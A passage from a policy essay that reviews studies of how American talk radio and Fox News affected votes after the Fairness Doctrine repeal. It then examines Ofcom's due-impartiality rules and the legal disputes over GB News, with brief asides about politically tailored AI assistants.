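The method works only if talk's share in 1980 affected later votes solely through the growth of talk radio. Nobody can prove this, but Pienkny tested it in several ways. The counties had followed similar voting trends from 1968 until the repeal. Those with the most predicted growth were slightly poorer, with average household incomes of about $20,500 in 1980 against $22,600 in the bottom quarter, but the groups were otherwise similar. When Pienkny repeated the exercise with three music formats in place of talk, the effect disappeared. It remained when talk's share in 1977 replaced the 1980 figure, so an unusual year of ratings does not explain it.

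These checks are good, but they cannot detect a difference between counties that began to matter politically only in the 1990s. The estimates also depend on which controls are included. With state trends alone, the shifts are 5.8 points for president, 4.8 for the Senate and 7.5 for the House. When Pienkny also controls for population density, rural population and college education, they fall to 3.1, 2.2 and 4.2. If three measured differences account for almost half of the effect, unmeasured ones could account for more. The House result is the least certain, because only 2002 shows a statistically significant effect when each election is analyzed separately.

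The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Predicted growth in talk's share of listening differed by less than six points between the top and bottom quarters. If that meant six more regular listeners in every hundred adults, about half of them would have had to switch from Democrat to Republican to move the presidential vote by 3.1 points. That is a large share, though the conversion is rough, since many people listen to talk only some of the time and may pass on what they hear.

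Pienkny's method also yields an estimate that talk radio caused about three extra deaths a year per 100,000 people from alcohol, overdoses and suicide. Pienkny suggests that listeners may have learned to distrust psychiatric treatment, and in a later survey people who got their news mainly from radio were less willing to take medication for depression. But the estimate of extra deaths could equally reflect some other trouble in these counties that the controls miss.

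### The Limbaugh show

Xiong (2024) studied the same question differently in *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism*. People hear more talk radio if they drive a lot and have few other stations to choose from. A national survey from 1994 and 1996 supports this. Among 1,657 respondents, those who drove a lot were especially likely to listen to political talk if their county had few FM stations.

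Xiong used this pattern to compare elections from 1978 to 2000, before and after Limbaugh's show went national in 1988. If Δ is the change in the Republican share of the vote, the estimate is

(Δ few FM stations − Δ many FM stations) in counties with long commutes, minus the same difference in counties with short commutes.

The subtraction addresses the possibility that places with few FM stations were turning Republican for reasons unrelated to radio. If they were, the gap should also have opened where commutes were short, but it opened only where they were long, soon after 1988. The estimated gain for Republicans is between 1.0 and 2.3 points, depending on the controls.

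Counties with long commutes and few stations tend to be rural, and rural America was moving right in these years for many reasons. Xiong's best check for this allows the effects of income, race, education and other county characteristics to change after 1988, which leaves a gain of about 1.5 points. Two other checks are weaker than they seem. Xiong found no link between commuting and Republican gains in the National Radio Quiet Zone, an area around the Virginia and West Virginia border where the government restricts broadcasting to protect scientific and military receivers. That test uses only 340 county results and is far too imprecise to prove anything. Xiong also found no effect in counties where fewer than 80% of households own a car, but the margin of error is about nine points either way.

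Xiong ignored which stations carried Limbaugh because a station's decision to carry him would reflect local politics, so the study does not measure whether people in a given county could hear the show. Amarasinghe and Raschky mapped reception in *Competing for Attention*. They located 347 AM stations that carried the programme and found that the signals reached almost the whole country. Differences in reception therefore could not explain much, so they measured competition for listeners instead.

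Amarasinghe and Raschky measured the competition that Limbaugh's show faced in each county with an index from the study of monopolies. It adds up the squares of the shares of a county's radio space held by Limbaugh's stations and by FM stations, so a higher number means less competition. FM stations prefer to broadcast in populous places, so the researchers relied on FM signals that spill into a county they were probably not meant for. Two similar counties can differ in how much of this stray music they receive, and that difference should have nothing to do with politics.

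Counties with less accidental competition gave Donald Trump a larger share of the vote in 2016 and 2020. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the show is associated with a vote share about 2.5 to 3 percentage points higher, but only about one point higher after controls for geography, population and past voting. Exposure was not linked to votes cast before the show began. Amarasinghe and Raschky calculate a persuasion rate of 10.8%, meaning that the show won over roughly that share of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The rough conversion of Pienkny's result implies a much higher rate of one-half.

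The studies disagree about when and where radio mattered. Xiong finds an effect soon after 1988 and Pienkny finds one by 1992, but Amarasinghe and Raschky see nothing clear until 2000. Amarasinghe and Raschky point out that Limbaugh's fame grew in the mid-1990s. Their list of stations comes from the show's website, so it may be inaccurate for the 1990s. The disagreement about where radio mattered is harder to explain. Xiong argues that talk radio mattered most in the countryside, while Amarasinghe and Raschky find little or no effect in counties with fewer than 15,000 people. The accidental overlaps they use may miss the inhabited parts of such counties, but Xiong's account would be stronger if a second method had confirmed it.

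Amarasinghe and Raschky also found that people in exposed counties held nearly the same views on abortion, immigration and gay marriage as people elsewhere. Republicans in those counties, though, were more likely than other Republicans to call themselves strongly conservative, and they became more opposed to stricter gun laws after mass shootings. Limbaugh seems to have done more to tie together the positions people already held than to change them.

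### Partisan radio under the rule

Slanted radio had also changed how people voted while the Fairness Doctrine was in force. In *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970*, Engist, Matzko and Merkus (2024) used archived station lists to work out when three conservative programmes reached each county. The hosts were Clarence Manion, Carl McIntire, whose broadcasts led to the WXUR case, and Billy James Hargis, whose broadcasts led to *Red Lion*.

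In counties where one of these programmes arrived, Republican candidates for the House gained almost two points relative to counties without one, according to ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), a summary from a social science data archive. Turnout also rose, unlike in Pienkny's study. Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, puts the gain at 3% within two congressional elections and says it partly faded later.

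Engist and colleagues found little sign that Republicans were already gaining before the programmes arrived. That supports their case, but stations chose whether to carry the shows, and a manager who knew the town well might have anticipated a political change before it appeared in election results.

McIntire's programme was on more than 400 stations by 1964, with an estimated 20 million listeners, an audience as large as Limbaugh's a generation later. So the doctrine alone did not keep one-sided programmes off the air. The networks shrank only in the second half of the 1960s, after the campaign of complaints and tax audits against them. By 1967, station managers had much more reason to fear a complaint than they had in 1957.

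Radio could move votes before the doctrine existed, too. Pienkny cites research by Tianyi Wang on Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose broadcasts in the 1930s reached as many as 30 million people a week. Roosevelt got less support in the 1936 election in places that could receive his broadcasts. Partisan radio has therefore influenced voters before, during and after the doctrine, though the doctrine could change how much of it stations were willing to carry.

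### Satellites, music and demand

Stations had other reasons to take up talk in the 1980s. Until then, networks sent programmes to local stations over telephone lines, which were expensive to rent and carried one show at a time. Many small stations could not afford the host, producer and call screener they needed to make their own talk show. Satellites let networks send several programmes at once for much less money, so a small-town station could fill three hours a day with a national star's show.

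AM stations also needed something new to broadcast. They had drawn about three-quarters of the radio audience in the early 1970s, but FM overtook them in 1979, and most music programming moved there. Talk was the obvious replacement because it doesn't need high-fidelity sound.

The repeal cannot explain why nearly all the successful hosts were conservative, because it freed liberal hosts just as much. Audience demand probably explains at least part of it. Limbaugh began hosting a local show in Sacramento in 1984, three years before the repeal. He constantly argued that the mainstream media were biased towards liberals, and millions of people evidently agreed.

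The timing is still evidence that the repeal helped talk radio grow. If technology alone had been enough, growth should have started sooner, since cheap satellite distribution arrived in the early 1980s, when FM had already overtaken AM. Instead, talk radio's audience was flat or slightly falling in the five years before 1987, then jumped in 1988. Xiong shows the same break in trade-magazine ratings, where the reach of news and talk stayed near 6% before the repeal and climbed to 15% by the mid-1990s.

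Limbaugh's programme went national in August 1988, starting with 56 stations, so talk radio may have taken off that year because the rule had gone, or because stations finally had a show worth buying. Both explanations could be true if the repeal made the show sellable. Limbaugh said in 2007 that, under the doctrine, activists would have telephoned the managers of 600 stations to demand replies until the managers gave up and cancelled him. He had an interest in saying so, but the campaign over bottle deposits in California had worked in much the same way.

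Pienkny overstates the case for the repeal by writing that a station that aired three hours of partisan talk had to air an equally long block from the other side. The doctrine never required that, but even a shorter reply would have cost the station money, and the station would have had to guess how much was enough.

Pienkny's instrument does not settle the matter either, because it partly reflects the effect of satellites. Talk grew fastest where there had been little of it, and one reason Pienkny gives is that satellites made imported shows cheap for stations that could not produce their own. The instrument also predicts growth from 1980 to 1995, and almost half of that period came before the repeal. If the instrument is sound, the study can show how talk radio affected votes, but not how much talk radio there would have been under the old rule.

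A second legal change, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, makes the repeal's effect harder to isolate in later years. The Act removed limits on how many stations one company could own. In *From the Pulpit to the Polls*, McRae (2025) studied Salem Communications, a company that mixes Christian teaching with conservative politics. Salem grew from 18 stations in 1994 to more than 100 in 2005. Most of that growth followed the Act, and McRae credits both the Act and the repeal.

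McRae measured Salem's influence using differences in radio reception caused by terrain. An engineering model predicts how strong a station's signal would be over flat ground and how strong it is over the real terrain. The difference depends on geography, not on where Salem hoped to find listeners. Between 1992 and 1996, a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised the Republican presidential vote by about 0.8 points, mainly in counties with many evangelical Protestants. The persuasion rate was about 3%. This is good evidence that a determined owner can use a chain of stations to move votes, but we can learn little from it about the Fairness Doctrine, which was repealed five years before McRae's comparison begins.

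### Why Fox News is a different case

Fox News is a cable channel and never needed a broadcast licence, so the Fairness Doctrine would not have covered it. CNN had been carrying national news on cable since 1980, well before the repeal. Congress might have tried to extend the doctrine to such channels, but the scarcity argument from *Red Lion* hardly fits cable.

The repeal is indirectly connected to Fox News through Roger Ailes, the network's first head, who had earlier produced a television show for Limbaugh that ordinary broadcast stations carried. The repeal made such a show easier to sell, and the show's success helped prove there was an audience for conservative opinion. But Limbaugh's radio ratings had already proved that, and a cable company looking for viewers in 1996 would have noticed them anyway.

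Fox News has also been easier to study than talk radio, because it reached some towns years before others. In a 2007 study that McRae cites for comparison, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that it persuaded 11.6% of its viewers in the places it entered. The effect of Limbaugh's show became visible at about the time Fox News was spreading, so Amarasinghe and Raschky checked whether they were really measuring the effect of Fox News. Counties with more exposure to Limbaugh were no more likely to have received Fox News early, and the radio effect remained when they added Limbaugh exposure to DellaVigna and Kaplan's analysis.

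*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used another source of accidental variation, the different channel numbers that cable companies gave Fox News in different places. People watch a channel more if its number is low. Where the channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The channel numbers were unrelated to the local characteristics that predict voting, so this is one of the clearer causal results in the field.

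They then built a model in which viewers prefer news that is close to their own views, and the news they watch pulls their views towards the channel's. A mildly conservative viewer chooses Fox News, becomes more conservative, and then likes the channel more. In this model, removing Fox News would have cost Republicans about half a point in the presidential election of 2000 and more than six points in 2008. The 2008 figure is much less reliable than the 0.3-point estimate, because it extends a small measured effect to viewers who watched for hours. Assistants tailored to different groups could create the same loop, since a user who picks the assistant that agrees with them may then move further towards its views.

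If partisan news moves people toward its views, taking them away from it should move them back. Broockman and Kalla (2022) tested this in *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* with 763 regular Fox News viewers. In September 2020 they offered a randomly chosen group of these viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week, and quizzed them to make sure they did.

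After a month, the viewers who had switched were 7 points more likely than the others to support voting by mail and 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. Much of the effect seems to have come from what each channel covered. CNN was reporting heavily on the pandemic while Fox News spent more time on violent protests, and viewers' ideas of what was important changed accordingly. The two party assistants' answers on the minimum wage also differed in what they covered.

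Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of causation than any of the county studies. But it covers only one month of an unusual election year and is too small to detect a change of a point or two in how people voted. When the payments ended, most people went back to Fox News, and two months later the effects had largely faded. Users of an assistant with a menu of viewpoints could hear the other side just as easily, but nobody would be paying them to do it.

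### When television brought politicians closer together

*Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2013) found that the arrival of broadcast television in the mid-twentieth century made members of the US House less ideologically extreme and reduced voter turnout. Exposure to radio was also associated with lower polarisation, but with higher turnout.

Campante and Hojman distinguish two ways a new medium can affect politicians. It can change what citizens believe, and politicians then adapt to those beliefs. It can also change which citizens vote, so politicians respond to a different electorate even though nobody has changed their mind. Campante and Hojman think the change in beliefs mattered more for television.

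Campante and Hojman's result is better evidence for the effect of a shared medium than for the effect of a legal duty to be balanced. Television spread while the Fairness Doctrine was in force, but radio had reached most American homes before the rule began in 1949. Both media offered a few stations that had to appeal to almost everybody, and that may have been enough to keep them near the middle. Cable later gave viewers dozens of channels and made it profitable to please a minority.

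### How much to credit to the repeal

To isolate the effect of the repeal, a researcher would need to compare stations that kept the rule with stations that lost it, while both had access to the same satellites, hosts and audiences. No such comparison exists within the United States because the FCC abolished the rule everywhere at once. All the voting studies rely on differences in where people were exposed to partisan programmes, so their results would be much the same if the programmes had spread for reasons unrelated to the law.

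Comparisons between counties also can't show how far the country moved as a whole, only that one county moved, say, two points further than another. If talk radio had moved every county by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect. If it had moved only the counties exposed to it, the national effect would be smaller than the gap between the most and least exposed counties. Pienkny's 4.1 points therefore do not mean that Republicans gained 4.1 points nationally, from talk radio or from the repeal.

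AM radio, FM radio and broadcast television all lost the rule on the same day but responded differently. AM stations, which had lost their music and could buy cheap national shows, turned to partisan talk within a few years. Most FM stations kept playing records. The big television networks still made their money from audiences of every political persuasion, and kept producing evening news for all of them. The repeal seems to have had little effect except where one-sided programmes were already profitable.

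On that reading, keeping the doctrine would probably have slowed conservative talk radio. Stations would have faced complaints and the cost of airing replies, and some would have chosen not to carry Limbaugh, though nobody has a sound estimate of how many. The doctrine would not have stopped Fox News. Judging by the 1960s, whoever held power would have been tempted to choose which stations faced complaints. Britain offers a better test of what a balance rule can do, because it kept one while satellite and cable television arrived.

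## Britain's due impartiality rule and GB News

British law requires internal pluralism from every television and radio station that Ofcom, the communications regulator, licenses. That includes cable and satellite channels, which the Fairness Doctrine would not have covered. Rupert Murdoch's company launched Sky News by satellite in 1989, and in 2007 Murdoch told a House of Lords committee that the channel would be more popular if it were more like Fox News. He thought it could become more like Fox without any change to the impartiality rules. Sky News never did, and for about thirty years Britain had no home-grown news channel that openly took a side.

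GB News launched in June 2021. Its founding chairman, the broadcaster Andrew Neil, wanted a centre-right alternative to channels that he thought leaned left, but he negotiated his exit within weeks. *How GB News became Reform TV* (Rusbridger, 2026) reports that Neil now believes the owners have turned it into the channel of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party. The law had changed little since Sky News began, so the difference between the two channels must come mainly from what owners were willing to try and what Ofcom would allow.

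### What "due" adds to impartiality

Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires broadcasters to present news with due impartiality. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, stresses that Section 320 applies the same standard to any programme about "matters of political or industrial controversy" or "matters relating to current public policy". The standard therefore covers phone-ins and panel shows as well as news bulletins. Section 320 also forbids the company that holds the licence from airing its own opinions on these matters, much as the FCC's *Mayflower* decision did.

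Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. For example, a discussion of the minimum wage need not give unions and employers equal time. What is appropriate also depends on the channel, what its audience expects and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Brooker reports in *Rusbridger says report shows GB News now 'Reform TV'* that an Ofcom spokesperson said due impartiality does not mean neutrality, and that how to achieve it is "an editorial decision" for broadcasters.

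The Code is strictest about news, which must be duly impartial in itself. In other programmes, presenters may give their own opinions on a political controversy if alternative views are adequately represented, either in the same programme or across a linked series. On "major" matters, generally those of national or international importance, a station must also include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight, in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely" ones. A host could argue against a higher minimum wage on Monday if a linked programme on Tuesday included the case for it, but not if the reply was broadcast a month later in an unrelated show.

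These rules are stricter than the Fairness Doctrine was, since the FCC judged a station's programming as a whole. In practice, Ofcom has sometimes come close to the American approach. Barnett accepts that it has been flexible with stations that are clearly even-handed across their schedule, such as the talk radio station LBC.

An AI assistant could hardly balance one answer with another the way a broadcaster can balance one programme with another. A listener may well hear both Monday's host and Tuesday's, but a user who asks about the minimum wage only once will never see a second, balancing answer.

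### Politicians as presenters

A typical evening show on GB News opens with a few minutes of the presenter's opinions, followed by four or five topical segments with a panel of guests. Several presenters are politicians. Rusbridger counts seven sitting MPs who have presented regularly, none from the left or centre left. Farage has declared £585,000 in fees from the channel between his election in July 2024 and December 2025, and his company owns shares in it.

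Rule 5.3 of the Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters "in any news programmes" unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. In March 2024 Ofcom published five decisions against GB News over Conservative MPs who had delivered news while presenting other kinds of show. In one, Jacob Rees-Mogg read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump. In another, he interviewed a correspondent about a series of killings in Nottingham. Ofcom agreed that the content itself was not partial (Tobitt, 2025, *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters*). It objected to a politician delivering it.

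GB News challenged the two Rees-Mogg decisions in the High Court, and in February 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed both. Wilkins (2025) explains the reasoning in *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*. Ofcom had treated the show as both a news programme and a current affairs programme. The judge held that the show had to be one or the other, and that it was current affairs, so Rule 5.3 did not apply. The general duty to present news impartially did apply, but Ofcom had to consider the full context and could not find a breach just because the presenter was a politician.

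The judge also thought Ofcom had probably failed a test in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows limits on free expression only if the law prescribes them. According to 11KBW's *Christopher Knight and David Glen in GB News / Ofcom Judicial Review*, a broadcaster could not reasonably have foreseen Ofcom's interpretation from the rule or the guidance. Unlike GB News, which sued, the American stations that misunderstood the Fairness Doctrine responded to a similarly uncertain rule by cautiously cancelling programmes.

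Ofcom had never lost such a case before, according to BBC News' *GB News wins Ofcom legal challenge over Jacob Rees-Mogg shows*. Ofcom (2025) decided not to reinvestigate the two programmes and withdrew its three other decisions from March 2024. It also dropped at least five open investigations into politicians acting as presenters.

In May 2025 Ofcom proposed to close the gap by banning politicians from reading or reporting news in any type of programme. *Politicians presenting news* (2025) says Ofcom did so because news and current affairs had become harder to tell apart and politicians were presenting more often. GB News and other broadcasters objected. ITN, which makes the news for ITV and Channel 4, supported the aim but wanted a tight definition of news. News Broadcasting, which runs Times Radio and Talk, doubted that anyone could write one. It argued that a football score or a musician's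 death might count as news on a live show, so the proposal could in effect stop politicians from presenting anything.

That October, Ofcom kept the rule but rewrote the guidance. Under the new text, a politician's status and known position on the subject will normally be relevant when Ofcom judges whether a news item inside another programme was duly impartial. Antoniou (2025), in *Ofcom clarifies rules on politicians presenting news*, illustrates how rare exceptions to Rule 5.3 should be. An MP might read a safety announcement during a live bulletin if a sudden lockdown had left nobody else in the studio. Stations that regularly use politicians should have another presenter on call or be able to switch to the newsroom.

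The broadcasters had a fair point about the definition, but the decision left audiences to make a distinction that many find difficult. The Media Leader reports that programmes mixing news with current affairs confused viewers and listeners who took part in discussions commissioned by Ofcom in 2024. They associated news with a studio backdrop, a presenter behind a desk, a rolling banner and a ticker. Stewart Purvis, a former editor of ITN and Ofcom executive, pointed out that Farage's show has all four, while the main evening bulletins on the BBC and ITV have no banner or ticker.

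Participants in the research for Ofcom's *Viewers and listeners have their say on politicians presenting TV and radio* were wary of politicians as presenters but did not agree on an outright ban. They also felt that politicians presenting current affairs had not eroded their overall trust in broadcasting. Byline Times' *The Public Wants to Ban 'Politician Presenters' Like Nigel Farage* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which the public opposed politicians presenting current affairs at all. The two findings need not conflict, because people may oppose the practice when answering a short poll question and still hesitate over a ban after an hour's discussion.

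Britain is unusual in allowing serving politicians to present news or current affairs. Barnett cites an October 2026 comparison by the think tank Demos, which gathered evidence from 37 media regulators. Apart from the UK, only Iceland and Malta could cite examples. Channels in the other countries are not necessarily more balanced, since a station can be thoroughly partisan without using politicians as presenters, as Fox News usually is.

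### The Sunak programme

The presenter cases were about who was speaking, while a separate case, which took almost three years to resolve, was about the balance of a programme. On 12 February 2024, with a general election due within a year, GB News broadcast *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, in which Rishi Sunak answered questions from a studio audience for an hour. More than 500 people complained, according to Stanley's *A fine old mess* (2026).

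Ofcom ruled in May 2024 that the programme dealt with major matters and had failed to preserve due impartiality. The audience had asked Sunak some critical questions, but hardly anyone had followed up on his answers. Ofcom called the programme a "mostly uncontested platform" for the government's record. GB News could still have met the rules with clearly linked and timely programmes, but Ofcom's *Decision* records that it did not. Because GB News had broken the same rules before, Ofcom later fined it £100,000 and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings.

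Spiked's *Ofcom's vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (2025) defends the programme, describing sceptical voters grilling a prime minister, and treats Ofcom's enforcement as a threat to free speech. GB News argued that the programme was meant to be the first in a series with different party leaders. It said it had been arranging an equivalent with Labour until Ofcom announced its investigation and Labour put its participation on hold.

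The High Court rejected the challenge on 4 December 2026. The judge was again Collins Rice. The court's press summary, as quoted in The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026), gives the facts that justified Ofcom's finding:

- An election was approaching.
- The programme had given the prime minister a high-profile party-political platform.
- Neither that programme nor any later one had included enough alternative views.

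According to the summary, Ofcom has a legal duty to uphold the public's right to impartial broadcasting. Crane (2026), in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, reports that the court also refused permission to challenge the fine.

The judge held that GB News should have made other arrangements in case the planned Labour programme fell through. "There was no plan B," she said, according to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026). A broadcaster that relies on a later programme for balance therefore takes the risk that it never happens. This seems right, although GB News has a reasonable grievance if the investigation did scare Labour off. Even then, it could have invited Labour critics of the government onto another show, or had the presenter press Sunak harder in the first place.

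GB News is considering an appeal. Its chief executive, Angelos Frangopoulos, welcomed Ofcom's and the court's recognition that the format can comply in principle, and said it would return in 2027.

The same judge ruled against Ofcom in 2025 and for it in 2026, and the two decisions are consistent. In the Rees-Mogg cases, Ofcom had treated the presenter's job alone as enough to prove a breach. In the Sunak case, it had weighed the timing, the guest, the questions and the rest of the schedule. Courts seem willing to uphold a standard that depends on context when the regulator has examined that context.

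Enforcement takes a long time. Ofcom found the breach three months after the broadcast, but it delayed the penalty until after the election, and the litigation lasted another two years. By the time of the judgment, Sunak had been out of office for more than two years, and no remedy could give voters the missing programme. The £100,000 fine was also small. On Brooker's figures, GB News lost £22 million in the year to May 2025, so the fine was less than two days' losses.

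### How one-sided is the channel?

GB News's critics say Ofcom has been arguing about presenters while ignoring the main rule. Purvis and Chris Banatvala, who was Ofcom's founding director of standards and wrote its first broadcasting code, accuse Ofcom of pursuing narrow "technical breaches" instead of asking whether the channel is impartial. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* that Banatvala also thinks Ofcom has drawn a false distinction between news and current affairs.

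Purvis and Banatvala tested the distinction by analysing a week of GB News's evening programmes. Of the 42 subjects they counted, 39 were news events of the day. Barnett treats this as proof that the distinction is absurd. These programmes do rely on the day's news, but so do most political panel shows and phone-ins, including some that are clearly not news bulletins. The count also doesn't measure how fairly the presenters treated the subjects.

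Barnett goes too far in writing that the distinction does not exist in law, since Rule 5.3 refers to "news programmes" and the High Court relied on those words. But his main legal point is sound, because section 320 requires due impartiality on political controversies in both kinds of programme. The distinction affects who may present a programme and how strictly Ofcom judges it.

Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, tried to measure impartiality directly. He recruited 20 journalists to review 15 hours of prime-time programmes from January 2026, along with an interview with Donald Trump from the previous November. Two reviewers scored each programme's compliance with the Code from 0 to 5, and the average was about 1.5.

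Matt Goodwin presented one of the programmes four days before he announced that he was standing for Parliament for Reform. Five people, including Goodwin, spoke for the right and one for the left. Goodwin interrupted the speaker on the left more than the others. Apart from a by-election and a short item on the Chagos Islands, nearly every subject concerned illegal migration.

The experiment with Fox News viewers suggested that the choice of subjects may matter as much as the choice of guests. Yet the due impartiality rules govern how a station covers a controversy but leave it largely free to choose which ones to cover. For example, Ofcom could make Goodwin invite a better opponent, but it could not make him discuss child poverty.

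GB News called the study "fundamentally flawed" and questioned its impartiality. It pointed out that *The New World*, the magazine behind the study, is politically partisan. The magazine was originally called *The New European* and opposed Brexit. The reviewers had worked for both right-leaning and left-leaning papers, which partly answers the charge of partisanship. A larger weakness is that the reviewers knew which channel they were watching and did not score any other channel for comparison. A score of 1.5 for GB News would mean something different if they had given Sky News a 3 than if they had given it a 5.

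The reviewers' verdicts on accuracy also need checking. Rusbridger criticises Goodwin for letting a guest claim that white Europeans had become minorities in several cities, including London and Luton. Rusbridger disputes this by citing the share of migrants in each place, which is a different measure. In the 2021 census, white residents were a minority in Luton, though not in London. Goodwin also let the guest say, falsely, that there "aren't any Germans" on the streets of Essen. The counts of guests and topics are better evidence than the scores, because anyone can watch the recording and repeat the count.

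The Trump interview shows how much can depend on the word "due". Trump said that climate change was a hoax and that China did not use wind power, and the presenter, Bev Turner, praised him for dropping "truth bombs". Rusbridger's reviewers both gave the programme zero. Ofcom at first saw no case for investigating, because guests had challenged some of the claims later in the show and the coverage matched what audiences expected of current affairs. Those challenges aired in the early hours of the morning in Britain. Eight years earlier, Ofcom had found the BBC in breach of due accuracy for failing to challenge the former chancellor Nigel Lawson about climate science on its morning radio programme *Today*.

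The cases differ because *Today* is a news programme, so the comparison depends heavily on the disputed distinction. The argument from audience expectations is more troubling, because if regular viewers come to expect one-sided programmes, a standard based on their expectations will become looser as the channel becomes more partisan. Ofcom later changed course and opened an investigation into whether the interview had materially misled viewers, according to The New World.

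### A system that waits for complaints

Ofcom depends heavily on complaints from the public, as the FCC did, and partisan channels attract viewers who have little to complain about. Nine of the 15 programmes in Rusbridger's study had drawn no complaints. The Trump interview drew more than 30. When many people do complain, as with the Sunak programme, they may never have been regular viewers.

Between 2020 and 2025 Ofcom received 1,221 complaints about climate misinformation across all broadcasters and upheld none. An Ofcom director told members of Parliament that this was probably because stations were broadly complying with the rules. It could also mean that Ofcom was reluctant to enforce them. The lack of upheld complaints is consistent with either explanation, as was the rarity of FCC rulings against stations.

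The problem would be worse with an assistant built for one party's supporters. They would probably be pleased with its answers, and nobody else would see them. Regular checks by people outside the user group, like Rusbridger's but with comparisons and blind scoring, would be more useful than a complaints desk.

While GB News was suing Ofcom for enforcing too much, a campaign group was preparing to sue it for enforcing too little. In November 2026 the High Court allowed the group to challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate TalkTV, another opinion-led broadcaster, over its coverage of transgender people. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), one of the three grounds the judge allowed is that TalkTV undermined due impartiality by letting presenters keep repeating the same views. A regulator under legal pressure from both sides may be tempted to act only on the clearest cases and leave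 gradual, persistent slant unaddressed.

### "The left-wing version of GB News"

In October 2026 a committee of MPs questioned Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's new chair, about Ofcom's treatment of GB News. Rusbridger's article *GB News is allowed to promote Reform, so I'm setting up Woke TV* quotes Cheshire as replying that he would encourage Purvis, Rusbridger and others "to set up the left-wing version of GB News". Rusbridger responded with a mock schedule for a channel called GB Woke, including an hour of Jeremy Corbyn, the former Labour leader. Purvis sent the committee an angry letter defending his record of impartiality.

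Barnett thinks that Cheshire either does not know or does not understand the law. Cheshire's remark describes external pluralism, whereas the Act requires each service to be duly impartial, regardless of what other channels broadcast.

The High Court had already considered a version of Cheshire's idea in *RT v Ofcom* (2020). Ofcom had fined RT, the Russian state broadcaster, in 2019 over programmes about the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal and the war in Syria. RT argued that Ofcom should have taken account of the dominant view in other media, where British viewers would already have heard the other side. The court rejected the challenge, holding that letting a channel escape due impartiality even for one programme "would severely harm the quality of political discourse ..." (quoted in Barnett).

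This is a claim about facts as well as law, like the US Supreme Court's assumption in *Red Lion* that the Fairness Doctrine gave listeners more debate, and it is hard to prove. Purvis and Banatvala write that the public trusts regulated broadcast journalism far more than any other medium, and they credit the duty of impartiality. The BBC's long history and the habits of its journalists could also explain much of that trust.

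Ofcom's leaders defend their restraint by citing their other duty, to protect freedom of expression. Cheshire called weighing the two "a balancing act". Barnett replies that the European Convention allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, and that the court in *RT* found due impartiality to be one of them. He is right that the rule is lawful in general, but Ofcom still has to justify each use of it, and its defeat in 2025 showed that it can fail to do so.

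Cheshire may have meant the remark as a put-down rather than a statement of policy. Ofcom's formal position is still that every channel must comply, and after the December judgment it said it had sent "a strong message to all broadcasters". In practice, Britain has moved some way towards external pluralism while keeping a law that requires internal pluralism.

GB News leans right, but no channel of similar size leans left, because the BBC, ITV and Sky still try to be balanced. GB News's founders would answer that the other channels already lean left and that GB News balances them. RT made much the same argument about the Western media. Whether people consider British television news balanced as a whole then depends on where they think the BBC stands, and Ofcom has no method for measuring that.

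GB News has also become harder to dismiss as a fringe channel. It averaged 87,700 viewers between 6am and 2am in December 2025, against 74,500 for the BBC's news channel and 58,300 for Sky News. Fewer people watch it in total, so those who do must watch for longer. All three audiences are small beside the millions who watch the main bulletins on BBC One. Average audiences don't show how many GB News viewers also watch those bulletins. That overlap matters for fragmentation, because someone who watches Farage and gets no second account of the day from a bulletin like the *News at Ten* depends on GB News to supply the other side.

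Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Reform has captured GB News. Ben Habib, a former co-deputy leader of Reform, used to appear on the channel up to three times a week and says the invitations stopped when he started a rival party. Rupert Lowe, who also left Reform to found a party, describes the same experience (Rusbridger, 2026, *GB News seems to have become Reform TV*). The regulator, Ofcom, is also vulnerable to capture because ministers choose its chair. Boris Johnson's government tried to install Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, and after a long delay the post went to Michael Grade, a Conservative peer.

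The government says it is considering how to tighten the rules. It might stop politicians from presenting programmes, but the same legal test would have applied to Goodwin's choice of guests and subjects if a journalist had made it.

If Ofcom instead tolerates partisan channels, which side gets one will depend on money. Unlike American talk radio, GB News loses money. It has cost its owners, the hedge fund manager Paul Marshall and the investment firm Legatum, £131 million since its launch. A left-wing counterpart would need backers willing to lose a similar sum. Ofcom grants licences to companies that apply and qualify, and British law has no procedure for sharing out channels or airtime among political and religious groups.

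## Broadcasters for separate communities in the Netherlands and Germany

Since 1930, the Netherlands has had the kind of procedure that Britain lacks. That year, the government divided radio time among associations that each spoke for one part of the population. This was external pluralism, but unusually, the associations took turns on the same channels and their audiences got most of their broadcast news from a common source.

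### Airtime for each community

By the 1920s many Dutch people lived largely inside one of several communities called *zuilen*, or pillars. A Catholic could attend a Catholic school, read a Catholic newspaper, join a Catholic trade union and vote for the Catholic party. Orthodox Protestants and socialists had similar networks, and liberals had a looser one.

Radio was divided along the same lines. Orthodox Protestants founded the NCRV in 1924, and a year later Catholics founded the KRO and socialists founded the VARA. Liberals mostly listened to the AVRO, which said it served the whole nation and wanted a single national broadcaster. In 1930 the government instead gave the four large associations equal shares of airtime and a smaller share to the VPRO, which liberal Protestants had founded.

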